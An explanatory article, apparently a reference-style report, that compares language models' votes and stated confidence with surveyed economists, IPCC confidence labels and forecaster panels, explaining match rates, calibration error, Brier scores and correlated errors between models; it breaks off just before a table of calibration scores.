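# Comparing language models' stated confidence with surveyed expert opinion

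## What is compared when a model is checked against an expert survey?

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question in an expert survey and, if asked, will say how certain they are. Since about 2023, researchers have given models questions that economists, climate scientists and professional forecasters had already answered, and have compared the two sets of replies. They look at both the answers and the model's *stated confidence*, the certainty it reports about its own answer as a number or a word.

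Much of the interest comes from the use of chatbots as a source of information. People who would never read a climate assessment or a poll of economists can ask a chatbot what experts think, and the answer usually doesn't say how many experts hold each view. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, tested models on climate statements because they expected the models to become a growing source of public information. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, gave two versions of ChatGPT questions from surveys of economists, partly to learn whether wide use of the newer version could narrow the gap between public and professional opinion. He found little evidence that it could. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, wanted to know whether models could serve as economic advisers.

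### One poll question, answered by economists and by a model

The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago regularly polls leading academic economists through a panel formerly called the IGM Economic Experts Panel. In *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll that appears to date from 2023 based on one panelist's comment, the US panel responded to the statement that the use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years would substantially raise the growth of real income per head in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. Each panelist chooses Strongly Agree, Agree, Uncertain, Disagree or Strongly Disagree, rates their confidence from 1 to 10, and may add a comment.

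Of the 41 economists on the list, 19 chose Uncertain and 18 chose Agree. William Nordhaus of Yale chose Disagree, and three did not answer. Uncertain is therefore the *modal vote*, the option that more experts chose than any other, by a margin of one. The average confidence of the 38 who voted was 4.6.

Gürdal and Torul gave 15 models nearly the same form as the panelists. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist, listed the five options, and asked for a choice, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Like a panelist's entry, each reply therefore has a vote, a confidence rating and a short comment. Across 885 propositions, the models' most common vote was Agree, and their confidence averaged 7.5, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

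The two forms differ only in that panelists may decline to give an opinion, an option the models did not have. Abstentions account for 17.9% of the human responses. Each model answered each question once, at a setting that nearly eliminates random variation, so the comparison is between a single model vote and a distribution of expert votes. The result is usually summarized as the *match rate*, the percentage of questions on which a model picks the experts' most common vote. A model that answered "Agree" to the question about AI and growth would score a miss, even though 18 of 38 economists gave the same answer and one changed vote would have made it a match.

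### Agreement, confidence and probability

Experts' confidence can refer to three different numbers. Suppose a pollster asks 100 economists whether the chance of a recession next year is 60%, and 95 agree. The *agreement share*, the percentage of experts who endorse the proposition, is 95%. The economists' *credence* in the recession, the probability they give to its happening, is 60%. The third number is how sure they are that 60% is the right figure, which might average 8 out of 10. A chatbot that gives the recession a 95% chance has mistaken the agreement share for the credence. If it instead says 60%, it has reported the experts' credence correctly, but it would look badly underconfident to anyone who compared its answer with the agreement share.

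The Clark Center's form records votes and confidence ratings but not the probability a panelist assigns to a statement, and the comments suggest that votes track that probability only loosely. Richard Thaler voted Uncertain on the AI question and added "Seems unlikely but who knows?", which implies a probability below one half. Eric Maskin also voted Uncertain, though he expected AI to raise growth very substantially in the end and doubted only the timing. In late 2025 the panels took up a similar question about growth over the next ten years. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Olivier Blanchard voted Agree and put a gain in productivity growth of half a percentage point or more at "prob >.5", so his vote commits him only to better than even odds. Darrell Duffie commented on the same question that he had clicked "agree" despite his uncertainty.

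Economists also differ in how they use the confidence box. Caroline Hoxby voted Uncertain in 2023 with a confidence of 10, explaining, "I am confident that this is uncertain." In the European panel's edition of the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, two economists described much the same state of knowledge but voted differently. Christian Leuz, who thought the range of plausible effects was wide, voted Agree with a confidence of 2. Ricardo Reis, who pointed to very wide bands around the estimates, voted Uncertain with a confidence of 9. Panelists also interpreted the proposition differently. John Vickers assumed that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI, while Jan Eeckhout accepted the claim on that reading but thought it uncertain relative to the growth rates of past decades.

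The Clark Center's headline charts combine two of the three quantities, because they weight every vote by the voter's confidence. Nordhaus's vote, with a confidence of 7, counts seven times as much as Thaler's, with a confidence of 1. On the 2023 question, weighting raises Disagree only from 2.6% to 4% of the US votes and leaves Uncertain at 50%. The shift could be considerable on a question where a small minority is very confident, and a model's score would then depend on whether the researcher used the weighted or unweighted percentages as the benchmark.

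A model's stated confidence may depend more on which numbers it usually gives than on the question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts on 13 measures and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for each score. About 30% of the confidence values were exactly 0.80, and more than 80% were between 0.70 and 0.95. They barely predicted how far a model's score would fall from the average of the seven (the mean correlation was -0.08). If a model answers a Clark Center question with "Agree, 8", its 8 cannot be assumed to mean the same as an economist's, and economists already differ in what they mean by an 8.

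### The model's own view and its report of the experts

A researcher can ask a model what it thinks of a proposition or what it thinks experts believe, and the two answers may differ, as they sometimes do in people. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a four-point scale, then guessed, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of the field would agree with each. A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents typically thought the idea was far more popular than it was.

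A model could fail in the same way. It could also fail in the opposite way, by describing the experts' views accurately but giving a different answer when a user asks for its own. Which failure matters depends on how the model is used. A student who asks what economists think about tariffs needs an accurate report of their views, while a company that asks whether a tariff will raise its costs needs a correct answer, regardless of what economists think.

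Some studies ask a model to report what experts think, while others may be asking for its own assessment. Lacombe and colleagues asked for a report by telling models to predict the confidence level that climate scientists had assigned to a statement. Gürdal and Torul's prompt is harder to classify because it contains a *role instruction*, a line telling the model to answer as a certain kind of person, here an economist. A model could follow that instruction by assessing the proposition or by imitating the average economist, and readers can't tell which it did from its vote alone.

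Evidence from outside economics suggests that it can matter a great deal whether a model answers as itself or as a member of the surveyed group. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), researchers had models rate their confidence in religious and scientific beliefs, either as themselves or as human participants in the study. On religious beliefs, the models averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 when answering as participants, close to the actual participants' 5.4, but between 2.1 and 3.4 when answering as themselves. On scientific beliefs, the two sets of ratings barely differed. If the same holds in economics, the wording will matter little on settled questions and most where a model's default answer differs from that of the group it is asked to imitate.

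### Polls, assessments and forecasts

Researchers have drawn on three kinds of expert record, and each holds different information.

The Clark Center panel is an opinion poll. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the center polls more than 80 economists through its US and European panels, and since September 2022 it has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behavior in question. "Measurable" means that the direction is clear, even if experts might dispute whether the effect is substantial. The center publishes every vote under the economist's name, so researchers can see how divided the panel was. Gürdal and Torul gathered 45,983 responses from 179 experts, including a separate finance panel, from 2011 to 2026. The poll is much weaker as a record of who was right. Nobody can settle the 2023 question about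 AI and growth before the 2050s, and Gürdal and Torul used a keyword count to identify 134 of their 885 propositions as being about what *should* happen, which no later event will settle.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors discuss the literature and attach an *IPCC confidence level* to many of their statements, in parentheses at the end of the sentence. The levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high, and the authors choose one based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 of these sentences from the three main volumes of the sixth assessment and asked models to supply the label for a sample of 300. They left out "very low", which rarely appears in the published reports.

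An IPCC confidence label records a joint judgment without individual votes, so it can't be used to work out what share of the experts agreed. Two statements may both be marked "medium" for different reasons, one because the evidence is thin and the other because good studies conflict. The label is also not a probability, since authors can have high confidence that an outcome is unlikely. Lacombe and colleagues scored low as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3 so that they could compute averages. This scoring treats the steps between labels as equal, which is convenient for the analysis but not part of the IPCC's scale.

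Forecasting surveys collect numerical predictions that can later be checked against what happened. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, collects predictions of growth, inflation and other economic variables from roughly 30 to 40 forecasters, including probabilities for ranges of outcomes. The bank publishes the individual responses without names. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers simulating the panel therefore cannot give each simulated forecaster the past answers of the real one.

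Other surveys include both specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists put a 14% probability on rapid AI progress by 2030. The Clark Center's question covers a similar subject, but this forecast is a probability and can be checked on a set date.

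### How to score a stated confidence

*Calibration* means that claims given a certain probability come true at that rate. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can't judge calibration from a single forecast, so they pool many answers and compute summary measures. Suppose a model answers five questions as follows, with an outcome of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

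| Question | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each confidence band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. In the 0.9 band, the model got two of three answers right (0.67), a gap of 0.23. In the 0.6 band, it got one of two right (0.50), a gap of 0.10. The error is 3/5 × 0.23 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18.

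The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. The last column sums to 1.35, so the score here is 1.35/5 = 0.27. If a forecaster's real credence is p and she states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q equals p, so she does best by stating her real credence.

Expected calibration error and the Brier score can disagree. If the model had stated 0.6 on all five questions, its confidence would have matched its 60% accuracy, giving a calibration error of zero, but would not have shown which answers were more likely to be right. Its Brier score would have been 0.24. If it had instead stated 0.9 on the three questions it got right and 0.2 on the two it got wrong, its calibration error would have risen to 0.14, but its Brier score would have fallen to 0.02 because its confidence would have separated right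 answers from wrong ones. A low calibration error is therefore not much of an achievement for a model that gives nearly the same number every time, as many do.

Both measures need an answer key, and with opinion polls the key is usually the panel's own votes. Gürdal and Torul divide the 1-to-10 rating by ten, treat the result as a probability, and count an answer as correct when it matches the modal vote. Under this rule, Hoxby, who voted Uncertain with a 10 on the AI question, has a squared error of zero, and Larry Samuelson, who voted Agree with an 8, has one of 0.64. If one colleague had moved from Uncertain to Agree, the modal vote would have flipped and their errors would have become 1 and 0.04, even though nothing about AI or economic growth had changed. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the rule conflates siding with the dominant view with being right.

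The word "overconfidence" covers two separate faults in this literature. The first is overconfidence about a fact, as when a model gives 90% to claims that prove true 60% of the time. Detecting it requires knowing the outcomes. The second is overstating a consensus, as when a model tells a user that nearly all economists expect AI to raise growth substantially, although 18 of 38 voted that way. The survey alone is enough to show this error, whether or not AI ends up raising growth. Lacombe and colleagues call a model overconfident when it labels a "medium confidence" climate statement "high". This is the second fault, because the model overstates the experts' confidence even if later research supports the statement.

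## Do models give the same answers as panels of economists?

Models usually take the same side as the economists, but they often choose a different answer option. Most of the evidence comes from Gürdal and Torul, who drew 885 propositions from 534 Clark Center polls. The US panel answered 759 of them. The most common subjects are international economics, finance and public economics.

Gürdal and Torul tested 15 models from five developers, with one older release and two newer ones from each. They left optional reasoning modes off, so most models answered without working through the question first. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Reasoner were exceptions because they reason at length by default. The study appeared in March 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on later models.

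### How often the votes match

The match rate ran from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Model | Match rate | Within one option of the modal vote | Correlation with the experts' mean vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| Grok 3 | 59.3% | 91.3% | 0.68 |
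| Grok 4 | 59.0% | 91.9% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 89.7% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 92.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6% | 91.9% | 0.74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.0% | 88.7% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | 54.8% | 90.8% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |

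With 885 questions, each match rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Grok 4.1 is too far behind the rest for its last place to be chance. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 scored well below the two earlier Groks.

A match rate around 60% is higher than the economists' own. The average panelist votes with the mode 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models do so more often. This doesn't make the models better economists, because the match rate only measures how often they choose the most common answer. A panelist votes for what she believes and has no reason to guess what her colleagues will choose, whereas a model trained on decades of economic writing may have learned the most common position on each subject.

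The near-match rates, all but one above 85%, are easier to reach than they look because Uncertain is the middle of the five options. A model that always answered Uncertain would be within one option of the economists' most common answer on every question except those where that answer was Strongly Agree or Strongly Disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the highest near-match rate, chose Uncertain on about a third of the questions.

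Grok 4.1 did the reverse, choosing Uncertain on fewer than 1% of questions, so it missed nearly every question on which Uncertain was the experts' most common vote. Its correlation with the experts' mean vote was still 0.66, the same as GPT-4o's, so the two were about equally good at telling which propositions economists favor. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the most common vote much more often but had the lowest correlation of all.

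All 15 models matched the economists less often on propositions about what should happen than on propositions about what is or will be true. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3.

Two years earlier, Coupé had asked ChatGPT each of his survey questions repeatedly to get a distribution of answers instead of a single one. ChatGPT 3.5 gave strong opinions, while ChatGPT-4o came much closer to an "average" economist. But ChatGPT-4o was more likely than economists to agree with unorthodox views about economics as a discipline. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had five models rate hypothetical policies but did not collect economists' ratings for comparison.

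### Why the models' answers look more uniform

Gürdal and Torul call the spread of answers the most striking pattern in their data. Economists chose Strongly Agree in 13.1% of cases and the models in 0.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the five flagship models to use the option, on 1.4% of questions. The models chose Agree 59.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for economists.

That last comparison needs a correction because the human percentages are based on all entries, including the 17.9% that are abstentions. Dividing each human figure by 0.821, the share of entries that contain a vote, makes the two sets of percentages comparable.

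| Vote | Economists, as published | Economists who voted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

Economists who voted chose Agree 40.6% of the time, and the models chose it about one and a half times as often. The two agreeing options together account for about 57% of the economists' votes and 60% of the models' answers. The models were therefore hardly more inclined to agree overall, but they almost never agreed strongly. The differences were larger for disagreement and uncertainty. Models chose one of the two disagreeing options in 27.5% of cases, compared with 17.9% for the economists, and they chose Uncertain half as often. The published figures make the gap on Uncertain look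 smaller than it is.

The correction assumes that the abstainers would have voted much like everyone else. If they would all have chosen Uncertain when pressed, the economists' Uncertain share would be 38.9% and their Agree share would stay at 33.3%. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, because some panelists miss a poll, as three did on the 2023 question about AI and growth. The same problem affects comparisons by subject. On health, education and welfare, Gürdal and Torul report an Agree rate of 72.4% for models and 40.4% for economists, and abstentions will account for some of that 32-point gap.

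Even the corrected table compares one vote per model with a whole panel's votes, so a model can look far more uniform than the economists even if it predicts every modal vote correctly. The Clark Center's 2023 poll on AI provides an example. On AI and growth, the votes were 19 Uncertain, 18 Agree and 1 Disagree. On a companion question, whether AI would have a substantially bigger impact on growth than the internet had, the votes were 25 Uncertain, 8 Agree and 5 Disagree. A model that predicted both modal votes would answer Uncertain both times, while the economists' votes across the two questions were 58% Uncertain, 34% Agree and 8% Disagree.

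Minority votes disappear in this way on every question. If half of economists choose Agree and a quarter choose Strongly Agree on each of a hundred propositions, a model that perfectly predicts the most common answer never chooses Strongly Agree. A fair test would compare the models' 885 answers with the 885 most common votes, but Gürdal and Torul compare them with individual votes. Some of the missing Strongly Agrees are probably real errors, since Strongly Agree may well be the economists' most common answer on well-settled propositions, but we can't tell how many from the published percentages.

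Differences between models are better evidence of distortion, because the economists' modal vote on each question is the same for all 15 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose Uncertain 32.9% of the time by the main count, and Grok 4.1 only 0.7%. Grok 4.1 chose Disagree on 43.7% of questions, and GPT-5.2 on 15.5%. Models that differ this much can't all be reproducing the modal votes.

### Disputed questions and recent questions

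Match rates fell after 2019 and were lowest on the polls of 2024 and 2025. Recent questions may be harder because the models' training data contains less about them, or because economists disagree more about them. Gürdal and Torul tried to separate the two explanations with a regression on 872 questions. They measured error as the average distance between the 15 models' votes and the modal vote, counted in steps along the five-point scale.

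When Gürdal and Torul used only the year of the poll to predict error, error rose by 0.007 steps per year, or about a tenth of a step over the whole period. When they added the standard deviation of the economists' votes and the percentage of economists who chose Uncertain, the yearly rise shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both measures of disagreement predicted error. Error was about 0.2 steps higher when the standard deviation was half a step larger, and 0.08 steps higher when the share of Uncertain votes was ten percentage points larger. When they ran the regression separately for each model, five of the 15 showed a significant trend over time before they added these controls, and only one did afterward.

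So the models did worse on recent questions mainly because the economists were more divided on them. But disagreement among economists explains only a small part of the models' errors. The regression with both measures accounts for less than 9% of the variation between questions.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data and fail where there isn't one. The regression is consistent with that explanation, but also with more mundane ones. Models tend to avoid Uncertain, and when most economists choose it, a model that rarely does will miss by a step regardless of its training data. The modal vote is also a less reliable answer key when opinion is split, and neither measure of dispute captures how narrowly the modal vote won. For example, of the two AI questions from 2023, the one about the internet counts as more disputed because it has both the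 larger standard deviation (0.58 against 0.55) and the larger share of Uncertain votes (66% against 50%), yet its modal vote won by 17 votes and the other's by only one.

Studies that score models against published research avoid this difficulty, because their answer key doesn't depend on a vote. For *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. They gave models a study's setting, a cause and an outcome, and asked whether the study had found a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. A follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), picked out 1,056 of these findings on which a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would expect different results. Proprietary models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, got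 60.8% of these contested findings right and 74.5% of the others. Open models got 51.7% and 63.8%.

Models scored 12 to 14 points lower on disputed questions even against a fixed answer key, so close votes are less likely to be the only reason for their weakness on such questions. The two studies measure different kinds of dispute, though. In the study with the answer key, four language models decided which findings were contested by stating what each ideological camp would expect, and two economics professors then approved more than 93% of a sample of these classifications. Economists might agree on a question that divides the ideological camps, or disagree on one that doesn't.

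*EconCausal* also ranks models, including five that Gürdal and Torul tested, by how often they correctly predict the findings of economics studies. Gemini 3.0 Flash comes first in both rankings and predicted 83.9% of the findings correctly. GPT-4o ranks third among Gürdal and Torul's 15 models for agreement with economists, but it predicted only 66.2% of the findings correctly, the second-lowest score among 12 proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with economists slightly less often than GPT-4o but predicted 74.7% correctly. How often a model agrees with economists seems to be only loosely related to how well it predicts what their studies find.

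In both tests the models had trouble when the right answer was not a clear yes or no. Across the *EconCausal* tasks they recognized 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but only 19% of the cases where a study had found no significant effect. Lee and colleagues also gave three economists ten questions per task. The economists scored below the proprietary models on the basic task, although the sample is too small to show who is better.

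### Questions from after the training data end

A model may match a panel because it can apply economics to the question, or because its training data included the poll, the press coverage or the papers behind the panelists' votes. One way to tell is to test the model on polls published after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the model was relying on memory, its error should rise sharply at the cutoff.

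Gürdal and Torul looked for such a jump in two older models, because too few polls came after the newest models' cutoffs. They compared errors on polls within a year and a half of the cutoff, fitting one line to the errors before it and another to those after, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error rose by 0.213 steps on the five-point scale (p = 0.028). For Claude 3 Haiku, it fell by 0.053 steps, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.664).

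Gürdal and Torul interpret the two results as a divergence between two kinds of model, one that relies on memorized precedents and one that may generalize to new questions. They add that the missing jump for Claude 3 Haiku doesn't prove generalization. Even the difference between the models is uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude 3 Haiku, calculated from its p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.29 steps to a rise of about 0.19, so the data don't rule out a jump nearly as large as Gemini's. The two models differ by 0.27 steps, with a p-value of about 0.09 if the estimates are treated as independent. The test gives moderate evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse and little evidence that Claude 3 Haiku behaved differently.

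A jump at the cutoff would not prove that a model had memorized answers, either. Panelists voting on a new tariff or a bank failure know what has happened, but a model whose training data end earlier lacks that information. A good economist who had read no news for a year would also disagree with the panel more often. To tell whether the model lacks facts or reasoning ability, researchers could describe the recent events in the prompt and see whether the jump disappears.

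The same worry affects economists who use models to forecast. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) vary the prompt to test whether a model's accuracy on periods covered by its training data carries over to later ones. Opinion polls allow a simpler check, because the panels keep voting. In *Extreme Weather* (2026), the Clark Center asked its European panel in September whether that summer's weather would lead to substantial upward revisions of the near-term economic costs of climate change, and none of the 15 models can have seen those votes.

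### Do several models amount to several opinions?

Gürdal and Torul found that pairs of models gave the same answer on 69.4% of questions on average, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists who had at least 100 questions in common. Agreement was almost the same for models from the same developer (70.8%) and models from different developers (69.2%). A user who checks an answer by asking several chatbots will therefore often see them agree, even if they come from different developers.

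They then sorted the questions into thirds by how far the economists' votes were spread.

| Questions | Two models agree | Two economists agree |
|---|---|---|
| Least disputed third | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| Most disputed third | 61.0% | 31.2% |
| All | 69.4% | 39.1% |

Gürdal and Torul stress that the ratio between the two columns grows from 1.7 to 2.0 as dispute increases, and they conclude that the models have converged on a shared outlook. In percentage points, the gap narrows slightly, from 33 to 30. Neither measure shows by itself that the models share mistakes, because two models that always picked the most common vote would agree with each other every time. Two panelists drawn at random from the 2023 poll would agree 46% of the time about AI and growth and 48% of the time about AI and the internet.

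The models sometimes agreed with each other on an answer that was not the economists' most common one. On average, the 15 models matched the economists' modal vote on 57.8% of questions, so a typical pair can both have matched it on at most 57.8%. Yet a typical pair gave the same answer on 69.4% of questions. The two models therefore shared an answer other than the modal vote on at least 11.6% of questions. The figure could be as high as 27%, depending on how often only one of the two matched the modal vote.

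Researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether these shared departures are errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of two models. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed this figure. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, the range the study gives as typical of human crowds, are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

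The contrast with people is probably overstated. The human range comes from earlier research, not from forecasts on the same 568 questions. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even among those who worked separately.

Exam questions avoid that complication because their right answers are fixed in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A user can't know beforehand which model will be best, so a vote may still be reasonable, but only as a hedge against choosing a bad one.

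Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in two large collections of benchmark results, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

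## Are models less confident where economists disagree?

Models state less confidence when economists are divided, but some lower it only slightly, and all of them are more confident than the economists on average. In Gürdal and Torul's comparison, stated confidence averaged 7.47 out of 10 for the 15 models and 5.78 for the economists. Among the five flagship models, Grok 4.1 had the highest average (8.41), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.04), DeepSeek Reasoner (7.27), GPT-5.2 (6.74) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (6.49). The models were also more confident than the economists in every subfield.

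The models' different mix of votes doesn't explain the gap. pstblog's *explore igmforum* (2016) found, in about 7,000 votes from the US panel, that economists' confidence depends heavily on which option they choose. Average confidence was 8.15 for Strongly Agree, 5.56 for Agree, and 4.30 for Uncertain. If economists had voted in the same proportions as the models and kept their usual confidence for each option, their average would have been about 5.5 and the gap slightly wider.

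Part of the gap may still come from how models fill in the form. An economist with a strong opinion can choose Strongly Agree, but the models almost never do. If a model shows how strong its opinion is only through the confidence rating, its "Agree, 8" may correspond to an economist's Strongly Agree.

### Confidence and the spread of votes

Gürdal and Torul tested whether models are less sure of disputed propositions by regressing each model's confidence on the standard deviation of the economists' votes. The standard deviation is 0 when every economist votes Agree, and 1 when half vote Agree and half Disagree. From the first kind of question to the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence would fall by about 2.5 points on the ten-point scale and Grok 4.1's by only 0.7. The drops for the other three flagship models were between these two.

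Economists' own confidence provides a benchmark for the models. In *Are economists overconfident?*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) analyzed 8,425 responses from 49 members of the US panel between 2011 and 2018. They tested whether economists meet a standard they call reflexive confidence, under which experts should sound more confident when their field has reached a consensus and less confident when it hasn't. The economists largely met this standard. Their confidence fell by about 3.1 points for each unit of standard deviation, and it was 0.9 points higher on questions in their own specialty.

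Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to disagreement almost as strongly as the economists did, while Grok 4.1's response was less than a quarter of theirs. The comparison is rough, because Kozlowski and Van Gunten merged the "strongly" options with the ordinary ones before measuring the spread and controlled for characteristics of the economists. The small gap between Claude and the economists could easily come from these differences in method.

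The standard deviation also doesn't capture doubt that economists share. If every economist voted Uncertain, it would be zero, and the regression would treat the question as settled. A model could sensibly report low confidence on that question, but the regression would not count this in the model's favor.

Models can also express doubt by voting Uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 Chat did so more often as the economists' votes became more spread out. Economists show the same pattern strongly. In Kozlowski and Van Gunten's data, a one-unit increase in standard deviation goes with a 48-point rise in the probability of an Uncertain vote. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku almost never voted Uncertain, however divided the panel was. A user who asked Grok 4.1 about a disputed proposition would therefore have seen little sign of the dispute in its vote or its rating.

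### How many of the ten ratings do models use?

Gürdal and Torul used Shannon entropy to measure how widely each model spread its ratings. Entropy is zero if a model always gives the same rating and 3.32 bits if it uses all ten equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equally used ratings that would produce the same entropy.

| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of ratings |
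|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.17 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.07 | 2.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro used the scale most widely of the 15 models and Claude 3 Haiku least widely. The economists have an advantage in this comparison because their figure pools 179 people, who could together cover the scale even if each one always gave a single favorite number. This advantage seems to matter little, because Kozlowski and Van Gunten estimate that differences between economists account for only about a sixth of the variance in their ratings. Individual economists must therefore vary their ratings a good deal from one question to the next.

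Models' confidence ratings also bunch at a few numbers when the questions aren't about economics. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

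### Does higher confidence predict a match?

Gürdal and Torul also tested whether a model was more likely to match the economists' modal vote when it was more confident. They regressed matches (1 for a match, 0 for a miss) on the confidence ratings divided by ten. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point of confidence goes with a match rate ten percentage points higher, as it should if the ratings were well-calibrated probabilities of a match.

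The slope was 1.18 for Grok 4 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1, both clearly different from zero. Grok 4's ratings were far too high on average (77% against a match rate of 59%), but they rose and fell about as much as they should have. Subtracting 18 points from each rating would have given a fairly good guide to whether Grok 4 agreed with the panel.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slope of 0.19 (p = 0.17) and Claude 3 Haiku one of 0.13 (p = 0.71). Gürdal and Torul conclude that these two models' confidence carries no information about whether they are correct. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude 3 Haiku, which varied its ratings so little that its slope is hard to estimate. The 95% interval implied by its p-value runs from about -0.6 to 0.8, which includes GPT-5.1's slope. This uncertainty hardly matters to a user in practice, because Claude 3 Haiku's average confidence was only 0.01 points higher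 when it matched the panel than when it didn't. Even the largest such difference among the 15 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro's, was 0.57 points.

Splitting the questions into thirds by the spread of the economists' votes revealed larger differences between the models. On the most disputed third, the slope was 1.65 for Grok 4, 1.15 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.03 for Claude 3 Haiku. So for some models, confidence was most informative on the most disputed questions, where users need it most.

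On the least disputed third of questions, most slopes were close to zero and some were negative. Gürdal and Torul's explanation is that confidence adds no information when the answer is obvious. The lack of Strongly Agree answers from the models may be another cause. When most economists strongly agree, a model that answers "Agree, 9" misses the modal vote with high confidence, even though its answer is on the same side as theirs.

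They also grouped the 885 propositions into 26 clusters of similar questions. Models were confident and usually matched the panel in settled areas such as textbook trade theory. In the most disputed clusters, particularly in finance and macroeconomics, match rates fell sharply, in some cases below 40%, but confidence stayed high.

### The calibration scores

In Gürdal and Torul's results, expected calibration error runs from 0.061 for GPT-5.2 to 0.391 for Grok 4.1. The economists, scored by the same rule, have an error of 0.218, which is worse than 13 of the 15 models. The last column below, added to their results, gives the Brier score that each model, or the economists, would have had by stating their own average confidence on every question.

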